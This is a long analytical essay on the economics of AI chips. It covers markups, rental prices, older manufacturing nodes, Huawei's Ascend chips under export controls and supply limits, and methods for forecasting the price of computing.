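The TPU v7 delivers nearly three times as much computing per dollar as the B200 when the chips are compared by price, but the B200 costs about half as much to produce. The results differ because Nvidia's price includes its own profit, while the figures for Google's and Amazon's chips are roughly what those two companies pay the firms that help design the chips and have them made.

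The production-cost comparison makes Google's TPUs look somewhat more expensive to make than they are, because Google's payments include a profit for Broadcom, its long-standing partner on the chips. The price comparison makes both in-house chips look cheaper than they are, because it leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on their own chip designers and software. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents also reveals little about their memory or the links between them.

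If Google's TPUs do the work well enough, Google gets computing for about a third of what Nvidia would charge. But the figures don't show that TPUs are cheaper to manufacture. A forecaster who added Google's chips to a series of Nvidia prices would record a sudden improvement in price-performance that came mostly from leaving out a profit margin.

### How markups distort price trends

A change in markup can also look like technical progress when both chips come from Nvidia. The price of a unit of computing is

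production cost per chip × markup / computing speed per chip.

Epoch AI puts the production cost of an H200 at $3,480 and uses a single price of $25,000 for the H100 and the H200, each of which counts as one H100-equivalent. From the H200 to the B200, the price per H100-equivalent fell by 41%, from $25,000 to $14,600, but the production cost fell by only 27%, from $3,480 to about $2,530. The rest of the price drop came from a smaller markup, which fell from 7.2 times cost to 5.8 times. A further price drop of that kind would require Nvidia to cut its markup again.

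Over a longer period, rising markups have probably hidden some of the growth in computing per dollar of production cost. Nvidia's gross margin was about 59% in the fiscal year when it launched the P100, so its products sold for 2.4 times their cost, compared with four times now. If those averages applied to its AI chips, the 37-fold gain in computing per dollar of purchase price from the P100 to the GB300 would be about 60-fold per dollar of production cost. This correction is rough, because Nvidia mostly sold graphics cards for games in 2016.

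In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2015), David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel examined a related problem in the prices of Intel's processors. Official US statistics showed processor prices barely falling while performance kept improving. The official index used a matched-model method, which follows the price of each processor from one period to the next. This worked while Intel cut the prices of its old processors whenever it launched better ones, but Intel largely stopped doing so during the 2000s. Its new processors still offered more performance for similar money, but the index missed this gain because it compared each processor only with itself.

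They used a hedonic index instead, which estimates how price depends on performance across many processors. In its simplest form,

ln(price) = δₜ + β × ln(performance),

where β measures how much more buyers pay for extra performance, and δₜ is the price level in period t once performance is held constant. A fall in δₜ means that the same performance has become cheaper, even if no individual processor has. They measured performance with benchmark tests and preferred prices from soon after each processor's launch, because later list prices might not match what large customers paid. By their measure, prices fell by more than 40% a year between 2008 and 2013. The official index fell by less than 10% a year.

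The same mistake is easy to make with AI chips. Epoch AI's sales table gives each model a single price for its whole life, $25,000 for the H100 and $37,000 for the B200. A matched-model index built from that table would show no price change between 2022 and 2025, although the price of an H100-equivalent fell by 41% when the B200 arrived. A hedonic index would capture this fall, but it couldn't show whether prices fell because production became cheaper or because the seller accepted a lower markup.

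### Rental prices

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, and rents can move in the opposite direction from production costs. A B200 probably cost less to make in 2026 than Epoch AI's estimate of $6,400. It would cost about $5,000 with HBM3E at $12 per gigabyte, a 98% packaging yield and a 10% rise in wafer prices.

Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17–21% from 1 October 2026 (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026). In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85. The percentages in that title are weekly changes, so small movements in these figures mean little.

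A B200 rented out constantly at $9.52 an hour earns back its $37,000 price in less than six months. The owner also has to pay for the server, networking, building and electricity. Even if everything except electricity cost $60,000 per chip, charging $1.71 an hour would recover it over four years of constant use. Electricity would add perhaps 20 cents an hour, and the owner would also need to cover interest and idle time. Most of the difference between these costs and $9.52 comes from scarcity. The supply of chips is nearly fixed in the short run, so customers bid the rent up to what an hour of computing is worth to them, regardless of what the chip cost to make.

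Scarcity also keeps up rental prices for older chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions put the rental price of the H100, a 2022 chip, at $2.74 an hour. At that rate, an H100 rented out constantly would earn about $24,000 a year, almost as much as its purchase price in Epoch AI's data.

The median advertised rate for an H100 in the same week was $3.53, 29% higher than the transaction price. A forecaster who compared an advertised rate from one year with a transaction price from another could find a large change in rents that never happened. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between chips. The B200 rents for $3.77 per H100-equivalent, which is 38% more than the H100's transaction price but only 7% more than its advertised rate.

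## Whether chips made on older nodes can compete

A company or country that can't get leading-edge chips, or can't afford to design one, can still order chips made on an older node. These usually cost less to design but more to run. Over its life, a chip costs

cost per chip = F / N + c + e × L,

where F is the cost of designing it, N is the number made, c is the cost of producing one, e is its electricity cost per year and L is its years in use.

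### Spreading the cost of a design

Only the design cost per chip, F / N, depends on volume, so an older node can be cheaper when N is small. In the fixed-transistor model, making and packaging a chip and running it for three years costs about $2,310 at 16nm and $900 at 5nm, excluding design. Suppose design costs $540 million at 5nm, as in that model, and $100 million at 16nm. The 5nm chip then costs $440 million more to design but saves about $1,410 per chip, so 16nm is cheaper overall for a company that needs fewer than about 310,000 chips.

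The model itself can't produce this result, because its design cost per chip is higher at 16nm ($136) than at 5nm ($108). It apparently includes the cost of a new design for every die needed to hold the transistors, although a package of identical dies needs only one design.

*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) compares older and newer nodes for data centres full of chips that each do one job. It counts engineers' pay, design software, licences for ready-made circuits, and lithography masks as design costs. A set of masks cost about $65,000 at 250nm and $5.7 million at 16nm. For a neural-network chip, the total design cost was $3.3 million at 40nm, $4.3 million at 28nm and $8.6 million at 16nm. Hardware and running costs per trillion operations per second fell from $100 at 40nm to $44 at 28nm and $18 at 16nm.

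Their baseline was Nvidia's K20X, at $17,580 for the same computing speed. Their figures give these total costs for replacing K20X bills of three sizes:

| GPU bill replaced | 40nm chip | 28nm chip | 16nm chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3.8 million | $4.6 million | $8.7 million |
| $1 billion | $9.0 million | $6.8 million | $9.6 million |
| $10 billion | $60 million | $29 million | $19 million |

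The 28nm chip saves more than the 40nm one once the GPU bill passes $326 million, and the 16nm chip saves the most above about $2.9 billion. The savings are very large at any node because the K20X GPU has no matrix units. They were calculated from a published chip design that nobody had deployed in such servers.

Khazraee and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, the "two-for-two rule". A specialised chip at least breaks even if the existing computing bill is more than twice the design cost and the new chip at least halves the cost per operation. In the borderline case, the design and the computing each take up half of the old bill.

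Most of the older chips' extra electricity use comes from their higher voltage. To run at about 600 MHz, the 40nm chip needs 1.285 volts and the 16nm chip needs 0.615. Energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage, which accounts for a factor of 4.4 of the 7.2-fold difference in power. A designer can reduce the extra electricity use by running more chips at lower speed and voltage, but only if silicon is cheap and the work can be done on slower chips.

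The argument for older nodes holds at low volume but hardly applies to frontier AI. In *Moonwalk*, the 16nm chip becomes the best choice at about 163,000 trillion operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit speed of 160 H100s. Designing the 5nm chip in the fixed-transistor model costs about 63 times as much as designing that 16nm chip. Even if this raised the threshold 63-fold, the threshold would be equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, far fewer than the largest AI companies use. Spread over the 4.5–5.0 million Blackwell chips mentioned earlier, a $540 million design cost adds $108–120 per chip.

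### Specialising now or waiting

A buyer can also keep using general-purpose chips and wait for them to improve. Economists have modelled this choice by finding the number of years, T, for which the price of a specialised chip would pay for general-purpose upgrades. If the specialised chip starts out s times as fast, and general-purpose chips improve at a continuous rate r, it does more work over those years when

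s > (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the upgraded general-purpose chips, relative to their speed at the start.

Suppose a buyer spends $1,000 a year upgrading general-purpose chips, and a specialised chip that is twice as fast as the current ones costs $1,000 to make and $80 million to design. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, as processors did at the peak of Moore's law, their average speed over the first 3.2 years is twice their starting speed. The specialised chip can therefore replace 3.2 years of upgrades, so it is worth up to $3,200. Subtracting the manufacturing cost leaves $2,200 per chip for design, so the project needs about 36,000 chips to break even.

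Slower progress in general-purpose processors makes specialised chips much easier to justify. In the economists' own calculation, which uses different costs, a chip twice as fast needed sales of about 1,000,000 when general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year, and 81,000 when they improved by 8%. But a company deciding whether to make its own AI chip is competing with Nvidia's chips, which improve faster than CPUs. If the performance per dollar of AI chips doubles every two and a half years, which is the long-run trend, the $80 million design in the example needs about 23,000 sales.

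### CSET's inference and the 12nm reply

In 2020, CSET wrote that competitiveness in AI "requires state-of-the-art AI chips", by which it meant 16nm or below, because older chips would make training and running advanced systems impractically expensive. It also wrote that a concerted effort by the United States and its allies could prevent China from producing state-of-the-art chips for at least a decade. The 33-fold cost advantage in CSET's technical report compares 5nm with 90nm, so it doesn't show how much China would lose by using 7nm.

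*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that good design can make up for an older node. It estimates how much newer nodes help AI and presents a design for a 12nm chip meant to match Nvidia's 7nm and 5nm chips.

The first part uses these costs and properties, all relative to 12nm:

| | 16nm | 12nm | 7nm | 5nm | 3nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
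| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Area | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Power | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Delay | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

According to the article's text, costs fall by less than 18% per node beyond 12nm, but its table shows a 38% fall from 12nm to 7nm. The article's wafer prices also make the newer nodes look too cheap relative to 12nm. The earlier estimates put a 5nm wafer at more than four times the price of a 12nm one, so the article could have made a stronger case for 12nm on silicon cost.

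To estimate speed, the article divides a chip's running time into time limited by arithmetic, time limited by memory bandwidth, and time limited by delays. A newer node speeds up arithmetic a lot but doesn't speed up memory. For a language model, with shares of 64%, 26% and 10%, moving from 12nm to 3nm gives

1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9.

The article therefore puts the most that 3nm can gain over 12nm at 2.9-fold, although arithmetic alone becomes 14.5 times as fast.

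This result depends on which chip the shares describe. The formula needs the shares on the older chip, but the article says it calculated the 64% for a hypothetical 3nm chip. If arithmetic takes 64% of the time at 3nm, it would take 14.5 times as long at 12nm, and the whole job would take nearly ten times as long. That would be close to the eightfold penalty the article gives as the conventional expectation.

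The second part presents Galileo, a design made of many small cores, each with its own arithmetic unit and memory. It leaves out hardware that a GPU carries for other work, and it sends data to the cores without waiting for them to request it. One version, G7, is meant to match the A100, and a larger one, G5, the H100:

| | G7 (12nm) | A100 (7nm) | G5 (12nm) | H100 (5nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
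| Power | 200 W | 250 W | 350 W | 350 W |
| Memory | 16 GB | 40 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Inference speed relative to Nvidia's chip | 2.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Training speed relative to Nvidia's chip | 2.2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Galileo's speeds come from simulation, and nobody has built the chip. The Nvidia results are measurements or figures that Nvidia published. A simulation can easily leave out problems that slow down real chips, so a simulated lead of 10% in training does not show that G5 would win.

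G5 also has a lower peak speed than the H100, because a 12nm chip that matched the H100 would exceed the reticle limit. G5 already fills the whole 830 mm² available. It performs worse than the H100 at training BERT, the benchmark closest to today's language models. The article's specification table also uses the slower, 350-watt H100, while the main version reaches about 1,000 trillion operations per second. The 70 GB language model from the earlier example fits on one H100 but would need three G5s.

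Galileo shows that a design can offset much of an older node's disadvantage if its competitor uses transistors inefficiently enough. G7 has about the same peak speed as the A100 and a much smaller die, and its lead comes from keeping its arithmetic units busy. But a company with access to 5nm could also build Galileo on that node. The article compares a specialised chip with a GPU, while CSET's cost model compares the same chip on two nodes, so their conclusions could both be correct. CSET's definition of state-of-the-art also includes 12nm chips.

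### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

China is a real test case because US export controls have kept its chipmakers from buying the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies increasingly on the Chinese foundry SMIC to make them. SMIC's best process in mass production is 7nm-class and fits up to 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is about half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin.

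This already counts against CSET's ten-year forecast, although CSET was probably assuming tighter controls than the real ones. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that SMIC kept expanding because it could still buy foreign tools and materials.

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, compares with Nvidia's B300 as follows. The 950's transistor count is an upper limit calculated from its area and SMIC's transistor density, and both prices are Epoch AI's assumptions.

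| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | SMIC, 7nm-class | TSMC, 5nm family |
| Logic dies | 2 × about 400 mm² | 2 × about 800 mm² |
| Transistors | at most 90 billion | 208 billion |
| H100-equivalents | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Matching one B300 takes five Ascend 950s in H100-equivalents, nearly seven for 4-bit arithmetic, and two for memory bandwidth. The manufacturing process explains little of the fivefold gap. Nvidia uses twice as much silicon, with perhaps 15% more transistors per unit area. The remaining factor of about 2.2 comes from how much arithmetic each transistor does, which depends on design, clock speed and power.

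Yield probably explains why Huawei uses small dies, even though they make each chip slower. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. By the same Poisson formula, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work. A wafer would then yield about 50 working 400 mm² dies or 8 working 800 mm² dies, so the smaller dies would provide about three times as much working silicon.

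Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its previous chip, the Ascend 910C, while Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents, so the Huawei system has about 1.6 times the computing capacity of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that the Huawei system uses four times as much power as Nvidia's, or about 2.5 times as much per unit of computing. A new system with up to 8,192 chips is due in late 2026, but chips far apart in it must share slower connections.

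H100-equivalents understate the usefulness of chips with fast memory. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the example of the H20, which Nvidia sold in China until April 2025. The H20 had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200 but was arguably better than an H100 at serving AI models. At the assumed prices, the Ascend 950DT provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, but less than a third of the 4-bit arithmetic speed per dollar.

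Software makes it harder for Chinese chips to compete. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but to use Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to. Even if the cost were a few times higher, frontier AI would still be practical.

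### The Horinger data centre

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates how much computing power Huawei has at one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, since nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. Blurred fans and water vapour above the cooling towers showed which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales four months earlier to work out which chips were inside.

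Four buildings at Horinger have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye estimate that these hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together provide as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, or between 3% and 12% across the interval. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

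Electricity is not holding Huawei back, as its Horinger site shows. The buildings in operation there use about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity cost as little as $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, and with 30% more power for cooling, the site's electricity costs about $110 million a year, less than 2% of the $6.4 billion Epoch AI estimates for its capital cost.

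(That capital cost is rough. At every stage of construction it works out at about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch AI seems to have applied a general rule and not Huawei's own prices. If the true cost were half as much, electricity would still add less than 4% a year.)

Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe China's rapid construction of power plants as a way to narrow the gap. Cheap power does let Huawei run inefficient chips, but matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million 910Cs. A company building a data centre of that size could probably afford the electricity, which would cost roughly $1.5 billion a year, but it couldn't buy enough chips, because Huawei had sold only 907,000 in total by the end of March 2026.

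### Why Huawei can't make more

The silicon for Huawei's processors isn't especially expensive. Before 2025, Huawei got around the export controls by buying about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC through another company. SemiAnalysis counts 2.9 million dies from TSMC, or about $170 each. Because the 910C used some of these dies, it is only a partial test of Chinese manufacturing.

SMIC can probably make enough dies now. At the yield estimated above, a wafer provides dies for about 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of them in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at nearly 50,000 wafers a month. SMIC has other customers and its real yields may be worse, but even at half the estimated yield, Huawei would need less than two months of that capacity.

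HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. It estimates this mix for Huawei's production that year:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
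| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese HBM therefore supports only 16% of the 1.5 million chips. Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory, for the part of inference that processes a user's prompt and needs less bandwidth. This mix of chips provides about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which summarizes the same research, puts the gap at roughly 25-fold.

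Chinese buyers want more AI chips than Huawei can supply. In September 2026, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. Huawei has unfilled orders, whereas it would have unsold chips if high production costs or electricity bills were the main problem.

### The missing supply limit

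A cost model divides a budget by a unit cost to find how many chips it buys. This works for a small buyer, whose order is too small to affect the market. For a country, the number of chips is whichever is smaller,

budget / price per chip, or the number that factories can supply.

Suppose China could buy all its chips either from Huawei at $20,000 each or from Nvidia at $40,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's average 2026 Ascend provides 0.59 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B300 provides 2.5.

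| Budget | Huawei, by unit cost alone | Huawei, with 1.5 million chips available | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0.88 million H100-equivalents | 0.88 million | 1.9 million |
| $60 billion | 1.8 million | 0.88 million | 3.8 million |
| $200 billion | 5.9 million | 0.88 million | 12.5 million |

Based on unit cost alone, Huawei's chips offer about half as much value per dollar at every budget. When the supply limit is included, the disadvantage grows from 2.1-fold at a budget of $30 billion to 14-fold at $200 billion, so a single cost ratio between two nodes can't describe it.

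Paying more doesn't help much when supply is fixed, because the extra money raises the price of existing chips or goes into factories that take years to build. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Arguments for export controls have shifted from chip cost to chip volume. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's estimates support this, since three million H200s are three million H100-equivalents, and Huawei could make only about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM. According to Bogaart and colleagues, China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power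 since 2022, and the United States 72%.

Transistor density and chip design matter little while Huawei is short of memory, but they may matter more by 2028. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11-fold as Chinese factories expand, and its advantage in computing per gigabyte to rise to 9-fold as its chips improve. Transistor density and chip design would then account for almost half of the remaining hundredfold gap on a logarithmic scale.

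## Forecasting the price of AI computing

A forecaster can estimate the future price of AI computing from its component costs, as the cost models do, or extend the trend in past prices. Some forecasters give the result as a yearly growth rate for computing per dollar, and others as a doubling time. Computing per dollar that grows at a yearly rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so it doubles every 3.8 years at 20% growth, every 1.7 years at 49%, and every 1.2 years at 80%.

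### Building up from transistors and cores

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu built a model of this kind in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They took 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, started with 21 features that might explain their speed, and ended up with two:

speed = 11.7 billion × C^0.919 / N^0.397,

where speed is in 32-bit operations per second, C is the number of cores and N is the number in the node's name. A core here is a single small arithmetic unit. The H100 has 128 of them in each of its 132 active streaming multiprocessors, or 16,896 in total. The formula gives it 47 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia rates it at 67 trillion.

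Hobbhahn and Besiroglu then extended the trends in core counts and node names until each reached a limit. Transistors stop shrinking between 0.7 nm, a little more than the width of a silicon atom, and about 3 nm. After that, designers can still divide the same number of transistors among more cores, until the cores get too small to work well. The smallest cores in the data had about 600,000 transistors each. The median dates for the two limits are 2030 and 2033. They concluded that GPU performance would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second.

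The low end of that range is already out of date. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 2025 gaming graphics card, reaches about 105 trillion operations per second. The high end could still hold, but it is of little use for forecasting AI hardware because the model leaves out matrix units, which already perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the H100. The model also applies an atomic limit to node names, which no longer correspond to any physical dimension. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu knew this but used the names because, in the past, the names had closely tracked the smallest real dimension of a transistor.

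The largest omission from *Predicting GPU Performance* is price. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers said they had wanted to forecast speed per dollar but found it hard to estimate how prices would develop. They also gave a rough conversion of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This appears to be mistakenly the figure for a whole chip, since a chip that performs 100 trillion operations per second completes about 10²² in three years. If the chip cost $1,000, the range would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations per dollar.

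### A limit on energy per operation

Even free chips would need electricity. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy an operation could use on any chip that works roughly as today's do. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × n + C × L × n × V².

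Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and n is the number of transistors that switch per operation. Each switching transistor charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

Q has a physical lower limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature, and a reliable switch needs ten to a hundred times more. The other quantities are less certain. For example, Ho and colleagues assume ranges of 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At the middle of all the ranges, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

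They drew values at random from the ranges many times and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. If the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times as many as the H100 performs. The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit around 2043, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 2037 to 2049. The limit therefore does not constrain a forecast for 2030. It is also too high for work that reads a lot of memory, such as generating text, because it counts only the wires inside an arithmetic unit. Ho and colleagues' figures for current hardware imply that fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes as much energy as about 500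 operations.

Electricity can stop the price of computing from falling long before chips reach the physical limit. If an H100 costs $30,000 and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the chip for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its price. If chips became free but no more efficient, the combined cost of chips and electricity would fall only elevenfold.

### Trends over time and trends over output

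The simplest extrapolation assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Researchers call this a generalized Moore's law. The main alternative is Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number ever made doubles:

Moore-type: cost = a × e^(−rt)

Wright-type: cost = b × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative output, and r and w set the speed of improvement. The two laws lead to different policies because under Wright's law, buying more chips makes later chips cheaper, while under a Moore-type law, the price falls on schedule regardless of how many anyone buys.

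Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened afterward. Wright's law forecast best, and the Moore-type law was close behind. A law that combined time and cumulative output fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison, which suggests that adding variables can make forecasts worse.

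The two leading laws performed similarly because output usually grows exponentially. If cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes a Moore-type law with r = w × g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) showed that Wright's law can do much better than a Moore-type law only if output grows unevenly, because the effects of output and time can't be separated when growth is steady. The paper's tests also used the true future output in Wright's law, which a real forecaster has to guess.

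AI chips could separate the two laws if their sales slow down. Suppose computing per dollar grows by 49% a year while the total computing speed of all AI chips ever sold grows 2.6-fold, as it did in the year to mid-2026. Then w is 0.42, and each doubling of output cuts the cost by a quarter. If the total later grows only 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law predicts that computing per dollar will grow by 18% a year, and the Moore-type law still predicts 49%. (Measuring output in computing speed is partly circular, because a better chip raises the total even if the factories make no more of them.)

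### Error bars for an extrapolation

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a Moore-type forecast is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

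K² × (h + h²/n),

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, h is the number of years ahead and n is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The h term comes from future shocks. The h²/n term comes from measuring the trend imperfectly, and it dominates when a forecaster looks further ahead than the data reach back. Ten years ahead, the bracket equals 30 with five years of changes but only 15 with twenty.

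They checked this against more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this correlation between years made the predicted errors fit. They also found that faster-improving technologies are less predictable. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year with a K of 0.24, while polystyrene costs fell by 6% with a K of 0.09.

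The 53 technologies are a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and left out 13 that showed no significant improvement, such as nuclear electricity. Their error bars therefore suit technologies that keep improving, and understate the chance that progress stops.

### The record since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the computing a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since the start of 2023, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. It covers 24 chips and divides everything sold in a quarter by everything spent:

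performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold).

TPP is peak speed multiplied by the number of bits, and prices are in 2025 dollars. Because the formula weights each chip by the money spent on it, the result mostly reflects Nvidia's chips. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much TPP per dollar as the GB300 in these data, but it accounted for only 3% of spending at the end of 2025.

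The averages below combine the estimates for individual chips, with an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 counted as 1.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100. It then rose to roughly 100% a year as they switched to Blackwell. The switch was nearly complete by the end of 2025, and the average rose by 2% in the last quarter. There won't be another jump until Rubin, or an equally good chip, takes a large share of spending.

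The 49% is the slope of a line fitted to twelve quarters of data that include one change of generation. The 36–66% interval comes from resampling those quarters, so it measures how precisely those quarters determine the slope. It doesn't cover the possibility that the next generation improves by a different amount.

### Why published rates differ

The choice of metric can change the rate more than anything that happens in a factory. The earlier comparison of the P100 and GB300 gives these rates over the nine years from 2016 to 2025:

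| Measure | Gain per dollar | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second in each chip's fastest format | 129-fold | 72% |
| TPP | 32-fold | 47% |
| 16-bit operations per second | 21-fold | 40% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2-fold | 8% |

The 49% trend also depends on the precision at which chip speed is measured, because the GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits. Repeating Epoch AI's fit with the GB300's 16-bit speed lowers the trend to about 40% a year. The lower rate is more appropriate for a developer who trains models at 16 bits.

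The price of computing also depends on the kind of chip. AMD's RX 7600, a gaming card, performs 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $270 in 2023. That is about 79 billion operations per second per dollar, more than twice the 16-bit figure for an H100. AI companies don't fill data centres with gaming cards, because the cards have too little memory and only slow links to one another. The price trend for the cheapest computing on sale can therefore differ greatly from the trend for the chips AI companies buy.

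The measured trend also depends on which prices are used. In Epoch AI's data, the performance per dollar of the same H100 chip rises 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, partly because its assumed price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and partly because prices are adjusted for inflation. Without that adjustment, the overall trend is 45% a year. The average also combines Nvidia's prices with Google's costs, so it changes with the share of spending on each company's chips. If buyers had moved a tenth of their spending from the GB300 to the TPU v6e at the end of 2025, the average would have risen by 15%. Someone who rents chips would have seen computing get more expensive in 2026, for the reasons given earlier.

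The start and end dates matter most over short periods. An analyst who applied Epoch AI's method in the autumn of 2024 would have found growth of about 10% a year, but over the next five quarters the average more than doubled, to twice what that trend implied. The dates also matter over long periods. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years (15–26% a year), compared with every four years (78% a year) over the previous quarter century.

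The longest record for AI chips, Epoch AI's doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, falls between these at 32% a year.

### How past forecasts did

The best-known forecast of the price of computing is part of the 2020 "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to guess how much computing the training would take. Cotra assumed that useful computing per dollar would double every 2.5 years from around 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* (2022) quotes Cotra's reasoning that this rate was slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years between 2008 and 2018.

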